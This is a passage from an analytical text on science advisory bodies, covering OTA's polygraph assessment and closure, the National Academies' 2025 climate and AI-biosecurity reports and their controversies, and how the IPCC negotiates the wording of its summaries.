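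*Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), covered only whether polygraph tests were accurate and set aside privacy, ethics and the test's usefulness in obtaining confessions. Its advisory panel included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade union official, and the psychologists David Raskin and David Lykken, who were on opposite sides of the scientific debate. In ten field studies of criminal investigations, examiners correctly identified an average of 86% of guilty people and 76% of innocent people, but the results for innocent people ranged from 12.5% to 94%. OTA found only four studies directly relevant to screening employees, and none had tested whether the polygraph worked for the purposes the administration proposed.

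Screening also faced an arithmetical problem. If a share g of employees is guilty, and the test correctly classifies a share a of both the guilty and the innocent, the proportion of people flagged as deceptive who are really guilty is:

ag / (ag + (1 − a)(1 − g))

When g is very small, false accusations outnumber correct ones even if the test is very accurate. The table applies the formula to 1,000 employees in each of four hypothetical cases from the Office of Technology Assessment. Numbers of people are rounded.

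| Guilty employees | Accuracy of test | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 47 | 47 | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1 | 95% | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 1 | 99% | 1 | 10 | 9% |

OTA left Congress to decide whether catching one leaker was worth casting suspicion on 50 loyal employees, the kind of value judgement that Jeffrey wanted experts to leave to others. Its analysts still made smaller judgements. For example, they counted inconclusive tests as errors, which lowered the accuracy rates, but they disclosed this and gave their reason. They did not recommend that federal agencies stop or continue using the polygraph, but called for more research if the agencies were going to keep using it.

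A senator who had introduced a polygraph bill with Hatch soon quoted the OTA report's conclusion that there was very little evidence for screening, in a statement that the CIA kept in its files. Hatch, who had sought an ethics inquiry over Carter's paper, was thus co-sponsoring a bill whose supporters relied on another OTA publication. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988) lists Kennedy and Hatch first among the bill's twelve sponsors. The Senate passed the bill by 69 votes to 27 and the House by 254 to 158, according to an internal CIA memo, *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988).

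The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 barred most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests or using their results. According to Cross (1989), the ban eliminated 85% of the tests then being given. But Congress exempted federal, state and local governments, so the law did not restrict the federal screening that OTA had assessed.

Legislators seem to have used the parts of the report that supported a bill they already wanted. A House committee had found the evidence for the polygraph inadequate in 1965 and again in 1976, so many members probably needed no persuading. It is hard to say what OTA added, as with most reports. Federal screening continued, but the Department of Energy later limited its use. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007) reports that the National Academy of Sciences questioned the test's accuracy in 2002 and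 made recommendations on its use, and that in 2006 the department stopped screening employees and applicants without a specific cause.

The polygraph report had no sentence like Carter's about national policy, but other differences may explain why it was used in a friendlier way. Leaders of both parties on the committee had requested it, experts with opposing views had advised on it, and a ban on polygraph testing by private employers did not threaten the president's most prominent defence programme.

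### Why Congress closed OTA

In 1994, Republicans won control of the House for the first time in 40 years, on a platform that included cutting Congress's own staff. A year later, Congress ended OTA's funding. The agency's last full budget was $21.3 million, about 1% of spending on the legislative branch, so the saving was mainly symbolic. Graves and Schuman (2020) write in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* that the most important reason for the closure was that Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, wanted to abolish a congressional agency to gain moral authority for deeper cuts elsewhere. At a hearing in 1995, a Heritage Foundation witness praised OTA's work as good and useful but still argued for abolishing it, which suggests that quality was not the main issue.

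In the debate, critics mainly argued that OTA duplicated the work of other bodies, a complaint a Senate subcommittee chairman had also made in 1979. The record after OTA closed counts against this argument, because other bodies did little of the work for a long time, even if they might have been able to do it. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year, whereas OTA had completed 15 to 20 a year in the early 1980s.

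OTA's slowness was a weakness, because a report that takes 18 months can easily miss the vote it was meant to inform. Blair accepts that it was one cause of the closure, but he later worked at the National Academies for 20 years and thinks the problem may have been worse there. The Academies still operate, so slowness alone does not explain why OTA closed.

The evidence on bias is harder to judge. Gingrich called OTA "a staff-driven bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats", but Senator Chuck Grassley, a fellow Republican who sat on its board, called it "one of the few truly neutral sources of information" available to Congress. Graves and Schuman consider resentment over missile defence and a perception of left-wing bias important reasons for OTA's closure, though much less important than the symbolism of the cut. Blair also plays down missile defence, but as a former OTA manager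 he has some reason to prefer an explanation that does not fault its work.

OTA's opponents were able to close it because it had few defenders. Its main clients were committee chairs. *The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019) reports that about a quarter of OTA's studies were for committees chaired by members of its own board. The election replaced those chairs and, by Blair's account, about a third of the membership. The newcomers did not know or care what OTA was, and the House did not appoint its six members to the board in the new Congress. A bipartisan group nevertheless came close to moving OTA's work into the Congressional Research Service. The Librarian of Congress, whose budget the move might have reduced, opposed the plan and helped to defeat it.

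Neutrality therefore did not protect OTA, but it is unlikely to have caused the closure. The Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office also avoid recommendations, and both survived. GAO does make recommendations, and it also survived, though it lost 39% of its staff between 1992 and 1998. A better explanation is that OTA worked mainly for committees, while the Congressional Research Service answers requests from every member's office. In Bimber's theory, an agency must be useful to its many masters as well as neutral between them, and OTA was useful to too few. The theory also assumes that power stays divided. By 1995, one party controlled both chambers and its leaders were determined to make cuts, so the goodwill of a few committee members counted for less.

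Recommendations might have won OTA more loyal allies, but the most likely ones would have been Democrats grateful for its work on missile defence, and they had just lost power. Open advocacy might also have ended OTA sooner. As it was, OTA lasted 23 years in a partisan legislature, although the management writer Peter Drucker had predicted that it would be a fiasco.

OTA's closure shows that refraining from recommendations does not guarantee an agency's survival, but a single case cannot establish how much this restraint helped, because no comparable agency made recommendations to the same Congress. In 1995, OTA faced a new majority, a campaign to cut spending and the loss of its patrons all at once, and no one can measure their effects separately. OTA is also an imperfect test of restraint because some of its reports did contain recommendations.

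### Successors

Congress began paying GAO for technology assessments in 2002. In 2019, GAO created a science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Blair doubts that GAO has matched OTA's peer review or its access to outside experts. Tudor and Warner object that GAO keeps its distance from legislators' daily work. They quote a Senate aide who was personally researching facial recognition after requesting a study and learning that assembling the staff alone would take six to eight months.

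Would-be reformers disagree about the remedy. *Bring in the Nerds* (Graves and Kosar 2018), a paper for the centre-right R Street Institute, called for reviving OTA's functions. Graves and Schuman preferred to expand GAO's unit and add a smaller, faster office to study emerging technologies. Tudor and Warner argued that Congress already has more information than it can use, and that a revived OTA would mostly add long reports. They proposed a Congressional Futures Office to serve members and staff throughout Congress, with services such as rapid technical analysis of draft bills.

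That design addresses the weakness that left OTA exposed in 1995, because an office that helps hundreds of members gives more people a reason to defend it. But it would weaken OTA's protection against error and bias, because staff who must comment on a bill within days cannot send their work to 100 reviewers. OTA's help with the Clean Air Act suggests a compromise: staff could give quick answers based on an assessment that outsiders have already reviewed. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA by funding it. The House approved $6 million for that purpose in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

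## Case records of the US National Academies, which recommend within limits

The US National Academies insist on objectivity, but their committees often make recommendations to officials if the statement of task allows it.

An Academies panel may make recommendations even when its instructions borrow wording from the IPCC. The Academies asked one panel, on limiting climate change, for "policy-relevant (but not policy-prescriptive) input". According to Science (2010), the panel still recommended that the United States set an emissions budget, a cap on total emissions over a set period. A national cap is highly prescriptive, so the panel either disregarded the restriction or took it to forbid only detailed instructions on how to meet a goal.

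### From request to release

The Academy's charter obliges it to investigate and report "whenever called upon by any department of the Government". The government pays the expenses, but the Academy may take no compensation, according to the text reprinted by the Congressional Research Service. Most studies still begin with a request from an agency or Congress. The National Academies explain that once staff and the sponsor agree on the statement of task, an executive committee of the governing board must approve it, along with the work plan and budget.

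The Academies then name a provisional committee and give the public 20 days to comment on it. According to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*, the purpose is to check that the committee has the necessary expertise and a balance of viewpoints. The Academies therefore judge objectivity for the committee as a whole, and a member with firm opinions may serve if other members' views offset theirs.

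Committees gather much of their evidence in public but deliberate in private, so that members can change their minds without outside pressure. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires most outside groups that advise federal agencies to work in the open. Congress exempted the Academies' committees in 1997 but attached conditions. According to GAO, an agency may not use a committee's advice unless the public can see, among other things, who served on the committee, what written material it received, minutes of its closed meetings and the names of its reviewers.

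Reviewers receive the draft once the committee is satisfied with it, and the committee does not learn which reviewer made which comment. The National Academies ask reviewers to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. Any recommendation should address a specific actor and lie within that actor's powers. If a conclusion rests mainly on value judgements, the committee should say so and give its reasons. This rule is more permissive than the Academies' general promise to avoid projects that require value judgements, and probably more realistic. Recommendations about budgets, statutes or the organisation of agencies may also need a separate institutional review. An outside monitor decides whether the committee has answered the reviewers, and after sign-off only minor changes are allowed.

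### Two climate reports on one question

In 2009, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for most federal limits on those gases. When EPA proposed to rescind it in the summer of 2025, two groups of experts reported on the science within two months of each other.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five people, all known for disputing mainstream climate science, to write *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* (2025). They argued that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that very aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. Their draft appeared in July, and EPA relied on it in its proposal.

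The Academies announced their own study on 7 August. Lowry (2025), in *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence*, said it would finish "in time to inform EPA's decision process". According to SEJ's *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science*, the study departed from usual practice because no agency had requested it and the National Academy of Sciences paid for it. The committee published its report 41 days after the announcement.

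| | Energy Department report | National Academies report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Five, chosen by the Energy Secretary | Sixteen, chosen by the Academies |
| Public comment | After the draft appeared | Before drafting, with more than 200 submissions |
| Reviewers | Not named | Named, with their comments kept confidential |
| Main conclusion | Warming may do less harm than most experts think | Emissions harm Americans' health and welfare, on stronger evidence than in 2009 |
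| Recommendations to a named actor | None | None |

The Academies' committee was also more varied than the Energy Department's group. *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* (Harvey and Waldman, 2025) reported that it included a former Chevron fellow and a former consultant to oil and gas companies, and that one reviewer had run the federal ocean and weather agency in President Trump's first term. People with these backgrounds had some reason to object to a weak argument, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among five authors whom the energy secretary chose for their known point of view.

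The National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) explains how the committee weighed evidence. The committee gave most weight to direct observations, treated climate models as useful but imperfect, and was more confident in a conclusion when independent lines of evidence agreed. It concluded that EPA's 2009 finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time", and that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute".

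The committee also had to describe areas of disagreement, and its report is open to criticism on this point. It did not cite the Energy Department's report, on the grounds that it was still a draft and might change. That is a reasonable rule for choosing sources, but the draft was the best-known statement of the opposing view, and EPA was already using it. The two documents cover many of the same topics, so a patient reader could compare them, but an official with only a week would have wanted a direct reply.

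### When a finding is advice

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued because the five authors had worked in secret. The Energy Department replied that the authors had only reviewed the literature, so the law on advisory committees did not apply. Judge William Young rejected this argument in September 2025. He wrote that calling the report a review "borders on sophistry" and that any reasonable jury would see advice on climate policy in it. But he refused to stop the EPA from considering the report.

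*Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*, from E&E News, reports that the government had stopped contesting the violation by the time of the final judgment in January 2026. The court declared that the group had given "advice and recommendations" and had not merely "assembled to exchange facts or information", as quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law*. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court was satisfied that the government had since remedied the harm by releasing records, and it dismissed EPA from the case. Young was applying a law about openness, so his ruling does not establish that the report's science was wrong. But the court did treat the report as advice, even though it told no named official to do anything.

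Under the Clean Air Act, a finding that a pollutant from cars endangers the public leads towards regulation. The Academies' committee confirmed the danger while EPA was taking comments on whether to withdraw its finding, so it in effect advised EPA that the agency's scientific case for withdrawal was bad. A recommendation would normally link the facts to an action, but here the statute already does.

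Advice of this kind is not necessarily advocacy. A doctor who tells a patient that their leg is broken implies that they should stay off it, but has not slanted the evidence. Whether the Academies engaged in advocacy depends on their aim and on whether they chose or presented the evidence to serve it.

### The case against the Academies

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, began investigating the study two weeks before it appeared. He called it "a blatant partisan act to undermine the Trump Administration" and complained that no part of the government had asked for it. The Academy's charter requires it to respond to government requests but does not forbid it to give advice unasked, so the charter does not settle that complaint.

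A year later, Comer (2026), who had nearly 1,500 pages of the Academies' records, wrote to their new president that the Academies had set out to produce a biased review. He claimed that they had already declared the evidence "beyond scientific dispute" in the press release announcing the study. But the phrase comes from the September 2025 release presenting the finished report, and Comer's own footnote cites that release. In the August announcement, the Academies promised to describe the level of confidence and any disagreement.

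The emails that Comer quotes are more damaging. On 31 July 2025, before the committee existed, the Academy's president, Marcia McNutt, wrote to Carol Cicerone, who had donated one of the endowments that paid for the study. McNutt warned that repeal "would mean the end to federal investment in CO2 reduction" and attributed EPA's position to "a handful of climate deniers". Cicerone supported using the money for a report on "the continuing need for CO2 reduction". An internal funding request listed the courts and Congress among the study's intended audiences.

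These messages suggest that the people who commissioned the study cared which way EPA decided. The finished report is narrower than the one Cicerone described, because the committee made no claim about whether emissions needed to be cut and set aside the cost and feasibility of cutting them. Its conclusion was predictable, but not necessarily fixed in advance. A committee asked today whether smoking causes cancer would also give a predictable answer. The decision to commission the study therefore looks partly like advocacy, though the report itself reads mostly as assessment.

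Comer made a better procedural point about the choice of reviewers. The Academies kept the climate scientist Inez Fung off the committee because her related work raised concerns about bias, but then used her as a reviewer. There may be a good explanation, since a reviewer has less power than an author and the Academies want reviewers with a range of views. The Academies have withheld the internal documents that might explain the decision, along with minutes of the committee's closed meetings.

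Speed weakened some of the usual checks. The committee held a closed meeting on 20 August, 13 days after the announcement, so the 20-day period for comments on its membership was still running if it began no earlier than the announcement. The Academies worked so quickly partly by choosing several experts who had already contributed to IPCC reports or to the US National Climate Assessment, as Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has 'Potential Conflicts of Interest'* notes. These experts knew the literature, but they were reviewing conclusions that some of them had helped to write. This matters less for rising temperatures, which thermometers record, than for harder judgements such as how far climate change has worsened particular diseases.

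### What EPA decided

EPA completed the repeal in February 2026. In its final rule, it concluded that section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards in response to global climate change, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Issues Final Rule to Rescind Endangerment Finding* (2026). EPA also argued that cutting vehicle emissions would be futile because the problem is global. Guillén (2026) reported in *House Republicans target National Academies climate report* that EPA had backed away from attacking the science.

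The Academies' committee had declined to address either of these grounds. Legal authority was outside its scope, which was reasonable for a panel of scientists. But futility is partly a scientific question, since it depends on how much the climate would change if American vehicles emitted less. The committee said it lacked the necessary information about future technology and the reach of regulation. With more than six weeks, it could perhaps have given a range under stated assumptions. The Academies had written the narrow task themselves and chosen the question that scientists could answer most firmly, and EPA then based its decision on other questions.

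It is doubtful that the report caused EPA's retreat from the scientific argument. Scientists had heavily criticised the Energy Department's draft, and a judge had rebuked the department over how it was made. EPA's lawyers may also have preferred the legal argument, because new studies can reopen a dispute about evidence, while a court ruling that EPA has no authority would also restrain later administrations. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes the repeal as aimed at impeding regulation of greenhouse gases more broadly. EPA still went ahead with the repeal, though the report may have changed the reasons it gave.

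In July 2026, states, cities and environmental groups challenging the repeal asked the federal appeals court in Washington to pause the case. In their motion, which Menton (2026) quotes in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, they argue that EPA replaced the Energy Department's report with a new analysis of futility whose methods and data it had not previously disclosed. Menton, who supports the repeal, considers this objection trivial.

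Critics accused both reports of advocacy although neither addressed a recommendation to anyone, so leaving recommendations out does not protect a body from the charge. It is unclear whether recommendations would have made matters worse, because there was no third report with recommendations to compare them with. The two reports also differed in authorship, openness and conclusion, so nobody can say how much of their different reception came from better procedure and how much from readers' existing views on climate policy.

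### The chapter for judges

The Academies' conduct is harder to defend in a dispute over the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. They publish this handbook with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, to help judges understand expert testimony. The fourth edition, issued in December 2025, included a chapter on climate science that judges would use in lawsuits seeking to make oil companies pay for climate damage.

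Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, calls the chapter stealth advocacy, citing emails released by Republican investigators in the House. In December 2022, an adviser to the Academies invited Michael Burger, a lawyer with a firm that represents cities suing oil companies, to write the chapter and suggested basing it on an article he had co-written. Burger disclosed his litigation work, and the committee overseeing the manual decided that he should not be an author. Two of his co-authors on the article wrote the chapter instead, and Burger kept contributing, in his own words, "behind the scenes". By Pielke's count, more than 40% of the text on linking extreme weather to climate change was copied or lightly reworded from the article. A footnote in the chapter acknowledged the article as a source. The two named authors reject the accusation that they favoured one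 side.

The emails are specific, and the problem does not depend on anyone's opinion of climate science, although Pielke has long criticised this field of research and the investigators had a political purpose. A chapter that tells judges how to weigh evidence can favour one party to a lawsuit without recommending a verdict. The committee identified the conflict of interest and warned the authors that bias towards legal positions "might inadvertently surface", but it failed to keep the conflicted person out of the drafting.

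The Federal Judicial Center removed the climate science chapter early in 2026 after Republican state attorneys general complained, but the Academies kept it on their website. On 19 July, President Trump threatened their federal funding. On 7 August, they announced an independent review of how the chapter was produced and took it down until the review ends (Clark 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). The Academies promise never to remove reports that have passed their peer review, though this promise may not cover a chapter in a joint manual. The evidence justified a review months earlier, but the Academies waited until after the threat, so an outsider cannot tell whether they acted because of the evidence or to protect their funding.

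How much these disputes have harmed the Academies is also hard to judge, because their leaders were already warning in 2025 that they might lay off about 250 of 1,100 employees as the administration cut research and cancelled contracts. Democrats then won the House in November 2026, and they plan to investigate what Halper (2026), in *Democrats Plan Investigation Into Climate and Science Cuts Under Trump*, describes as an organised campaign to delegitimise climate science. Bimber's theory of many masters predicts such reversals, and an adviser who had pleased only the outgoing majority would now be in difficulty.

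### AI and biosecurity

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the Academies' report on AI and biological threats, originated in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order told the Defense Department to commission a study of how AI could increase biological risks and how it could reduce them. It explicitly asked for recommendations, so this committee, unlike the climate committee, was allowed to make them. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Academies published the report that March.

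The committee considered tasks of increasing difficulty rather than giving a single verdict on whether AI is dangerous in biology. It found that existing tools could help design fairly simple molecules, including toxins. They were much less able to make a known virus more dangerous, and none could design an entirely new one, largely because the data needed to train such a tool did not exist. An attacker would also still have to make the agent in a laboratory.

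The committee dealt with uncertainty about the future by making its advice conditional rather than predicting when AI would be able to design a virus. It recommended that the government watch for developments that would change the assessment, especially new datasets linking the genes of viruses to their behaviour, and reassess the risk if they appeared. It also recommended investment in biological data and in AI tools for defence against disease, because the same methods can speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Weighing those benefits against the risks requires a value judgement, which the sponsor had asked the committee to make.

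New evidence weakened one of the assessment's findings after six months. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. They started from a well-studied virus that is harmless to people, so their result falls well short of designing a human pathogen. The advice to keep watching for such advances remained sound, and an official who followed it would have known to look at the evidence again.

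## Studies of how the UN climate panel writes and approves its reports

Unlike the National Academies' committees, which settle their conclusions in private, delegates to the IPCC argue over the wording of its summaries in front of reporters from the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a news service that covers UN environmental talks. Outsiders can therefore follow, sentence by sentence, how experts who are not allowed to make recommendations work when they must agree on a text with governments that have a great deal at stake.

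Researchers have used these meeting records alongside interviews and their own observation. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) draws on interviews with participants, observation of approval sessions and counts of how often the *Bulletin* mentioned each country. *Processes* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) collects work by several social scientists, including a study for which De Pryck observed plenary meetings between 2014 and 2022. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares drafts of eight summaries with the versions governments approved. *Science for transformative change* uses interviews from 2020. Of about 60 IPCC experts invited, 18 accepted, only three of them from the global South, so their views may not be typical.

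### From outline to summary

Governments decide whether the IPCC will produce a report. After a scoping meeting of officials, academics and observers, they approve an outline of its chapters and topics. According to De Pryck and Hulme, some oil-producing countries have opposed the words "fossil fuel" at this stage.

The volunteer authors then write in three working groups, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions. Nearly 800 experts worked on the latest full assessment. They reviewed more than 66,000 articles, received 200,000 comments on their drafts and produced over 8,000 pages. Few ministers will read that much, so most of the political attention goes to each group's Summary for Policymakers, which is usually about 30 pages long before governments revise it.

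A smaller team, normally two authors from each chapter, drafts the summary under the scientists who chair the working group. Hughes found that 60% of the drafters in the last two assessments came from 14 countries, and about a third from the United States, Germany and Britain. Governments send written comments, the team revises its draft, and delegates then meet the authors for about a week to approve the text line by line.

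Governments "accept" the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without discussing them line by line. But the IPCC (2024) lets authors change a chapter afterwards if it is inconsistent with the approved summary. This is odd, since a summary ought to follow from its chapters, and it gives governments some indirect influence over text they never negotiated. The IPCC has to identify such changes in writing, so readers can check them. Governments can also change the rules, and the IPCC (2013) lists seven amendments to its procedures between 2003 and 2013.

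### What line-by-line approval lets governments change

At an approval session, staff project each sentence on a screen, and the authors responsible for it sit on the podium to explain the evidence. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether each proposal fits the underlying chapter. If the plenary cannot agree, the delegations that disagree draft a compromise with the authors in a side meeting. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak.

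This gives the authors nearly a veto over new claims, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if governments altered a statement without the authors' consent. They have much less power to keep a statement in, because governments can agree to delete it, and a few determined delegations can go on objecting until the meeting runs out of time. Line-by-line approval therefore protects against false statements better than it protects against omissions.

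A government that objects alone is in a weaker position, because the IPCC can record its dissent in a footnote and delegates dislike seeing their country named there. At a session in Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al Sabban objected to text that a side meeting had settled in his delegation's absence. When the lead author, Ben Santer, lost his temper, Al Sabban replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew the objection once it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

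Some contested findings survive the approval process, including the carbon budget, which is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it at the approval session in 2013, where one complaint was that it ignored other greenhouse gases. *Changing climate change*, a study based partly on interviews with the panel's authors, reports that they had heard rumours of resistance and had prepared their support for each sentence in advance. The passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275 during review and approval.

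A year later, governments disagreed over a set of figures in the report of the working group on cutting emissions. The figures sorted countries' emissions by income. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and were bitterly divided over whether to keep the old distinction between developed countries, which had binding targets, and developing countries, which did not. Hughes shows from written comments that developed countries generally wanted more attention to present and future emissions, while developing countries stressed past ones. Both sets of numbers can be accurate, which is why choosing categories is such an effective way to frame evidence selectively. A side group met over three days without agreeing, and governments deleted the figures and the accompanying paragraphs. A section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The authors published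 the missing figures in the journal *Science*.

The authors could defend the carbon budget as a physical relationship that their chapter had established. But several ways of grouping countries were defensible, so they could not say that the evidence required them to sort countries by income. That probably made the figures easier to remove. Authors sometimes win such arguments by other means. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 Synthesis Report, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

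Much of the bargaining concerns single words. In the latest assessment, Saudi Arabia tried seven times to insert "unabated" into statements about cutting emissions, which would have limited those statements to emissions that are not captured. In 2023, it opposed a line from Finland describing fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and the line stayed out of the summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*. An objection can also make the text more specific. When Saudi Arabia challenged the statement that human influence had "unequivocally" warmed the climate system, the authors kept the adverb but replaced "the climate system" with the atmosphere, ocean and land.

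The most systematic evidence is the most favourable to governments. Mach and colleagues found that all eight summaries grew during review and approval, by between 17% and 53%, and that half of them became easier to read on a standard score. They also classified all 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on impacts. The summary's authors made 598 of these before the plenary opened, mostly in response to written comments, and the other 288 came from the plenary. The authors' changes mainly concerned clarity, rigour and explanation. Policy relevance accounted for 15% of the purposes behind the plenary's changes and 6% of those behind the authors' changes.

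These counts correct the impression, common in scientists' memoirs, that approval consists mainly of sabotage. But the team had an interest in the result, because one member, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group whose summary they examined most closely. He called the process "a little jewel" in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* (Inside Climate News). The team also judged the purpose of each change themselves. Their counts give a corrected typo the same weight as a deleted graph, and they chose a different summary from the one that lost the income figures.

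Participation is narrower than the phrase "approved by the world's governments" suggests. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the sessions Hughes examined, 104 sent a single delegate, who could not attend two side meetings at once. In the latest round, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. The *Bulletin* does not name countries when it reports on side meetings, so this count leaves out some of the hardest bargaining.

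The meeting records also don't cover what authors leave out beforehand. De Pryck and Hulme describe authors who expect a fight over a contentious finding and so keep it in the main report but out of the summary. In *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, a lead author on the 2014 health chapter suggests that authors may learn from repeated criticism to avoid clear statements. Several experts in the 2020 interviews said that they avoid being prescriptive by discussing options and consequences rather than responsibility. This helps a text get through the plenary, but who emits the most is a matter of fact, and leaving it out suits the largest emitters.

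Defenders of the process reply that approval gives governments ownership of the findings, so they cannot dispute them later. *Science for transformative change* quotes one expert who says that approval takes "arguments about science off the table" at climate negotiations. Approval does not always prevent such arguments. In 2018, the United States joined in approving the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming but put on record that approval did not mean endorsement. Later that year, it sided with Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate conference.

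### The burning embers diagram

The UN climate treaty commits governments to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define "dangerous". In 2001, the IPCC authors who assessed climate impacts published a diagram to help governments decide what the word should mean. It had a temperature scale and a column for each of several kinds of risk, such as extreme weather or harm to threatened ecosystems. Each column changed gradually from white through yellow to red as the temperature rose, and people began to call the diagram "burning embers". The blurred colours conveyed both uncertainty and the authors' judgement in combining evidence from many regions. In later interviews, the diagram's creators said they had wanted to judge only the evidence and leave governments to judge what was dangerous.

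Reviewers objected to this division of labour for opposite reasons. One reviewer for the US government thought that even implying that science could inform a judgement of danger was too close to prescribing policy. Others complained that the diagram put the start of danger too late. Reviewers were divided in the same way over the chapter's next version, for the 2007 report. An American reviewer found it far too normative, verging on the "theological". A German reviewer wanted more discussion of the proposal to limit warming to 2 °C, which was then gaining political support.

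Jasanoff's idea that countries test public knowledge differently may explain this disagreement. So may national interest, since the United States had rejected binding targets while the European Union favoured the 2 °C limit, and each reviewer's idea of proper science suited their government. The comments alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. In both cases, the authors had no neutral option, because discussing 2 °C would seem prescriptive to one reviewer and ignoring it would seem evasive to the other.

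A draft of the diagram for the 2014 assessment included dotted lines that related the risks to warming of 1.5 °C and 2 °C. At the approval session, Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all of the lines "so as to appear scientifically neutral", in the *Bulletin*'s words. Governments had by then adopted 2 °C as a goal, so a line there would have helped them compare the risks with their own target. Removing the lines would have changed how neutral the diagram looked and made it slightly harder to use, but the colours and temperatures would have stayed the same, so readers could still have found the risk at 2 °C.

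### Pathways that rely on carbon removal

The working group on cutting emissions reports modelled pathways, which are combinations of energy, land use and emissions that would keep warming below a chosen limit. Most come from integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a simple model of the climate and calculate the cheapest way to stay within that limit. In the 2014 assessment, many of the pathways that met the 2 °C limit relied on burning crops for energy and storing the carbon, which nobody had done at near the scale in those pathways.

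The way economists treat future costs helps to explain why the models chose it. They usually count a future cost as smaller than the same cost today, by applying a discount rate r. A cost C that falls due in t years then has a present value of:

C / (1 + r)^t

Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide today costs $50, and that removing a tonne from the air in 50 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5%, the later removal has a present value of about $17, so the cheapest route in a model is to emit now and remove later. At 2%, the present value is about $74, so it is cheaper to cut emissions today. In this example, the discount rate determines whether the route depends on carbon removal, and choosing the rate is partly a judgement about how much the present generation owes to later ones.

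Critics such as Oliver Geden and Kevin Anderson accused the modellers of telling politicians what they wanted to hear, namely that their targets were still within reach although they had done little to meet them. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, add that the IPCC avoided the question of whether societies would accept such vast plantations, and understated how heavily its scenarios relied on them. On this view, the IPCC never recommended the plantations, but they appeared in so many of its pathways that readers came to regard them as part of any realistic plan.

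The defence is that including carbon removal kept the options open. Governments had chosen the temperature limit, and if the IPCC had ruled out carbon removal, it would in effect have been telling them to give up the limit, which would also have been a political message. A pathway only describes what would follow from certain assumptions. This defence works well for each pathway but less well for the whole collection, because when nearly every pathway relies on carbon removal, readers will assume that it is already available.

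The 2018 report on 1.5 °C dealt with the problem better by presenting four illustrative pathways side by side. One cut energy demand sharply and used no crops for carbon removal, so readers could see that heavy reliance on removal was a choice. Modellers have also begun to explore futures in which economic growth is no longer an automatic goal. If the IPCC gave those futures prominence, critics on the other side would probably accuse it of being prescriptive too.

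The critics' claim that the pathways caused governments to plan for carbon removal is less well supported. Officials may well have read about the technology in IPCC reports. But a government that promises net-zero emissions needs a way to offset the emissions it cannot eliminate from flights and farms, and might have turned to carbon removal without the IPCC.

### Too cautious or too alarming?

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by between 18 and 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the ocean. Some new results pointed to a much faster rise, but the methods were untested and the authors could not agree on them. They noted the exclusion in the summary. But the 2001 report's range had gone up to 88 centimetres, so a reader comparing the two headline figures could easily conclude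 that the danger had shrunk.

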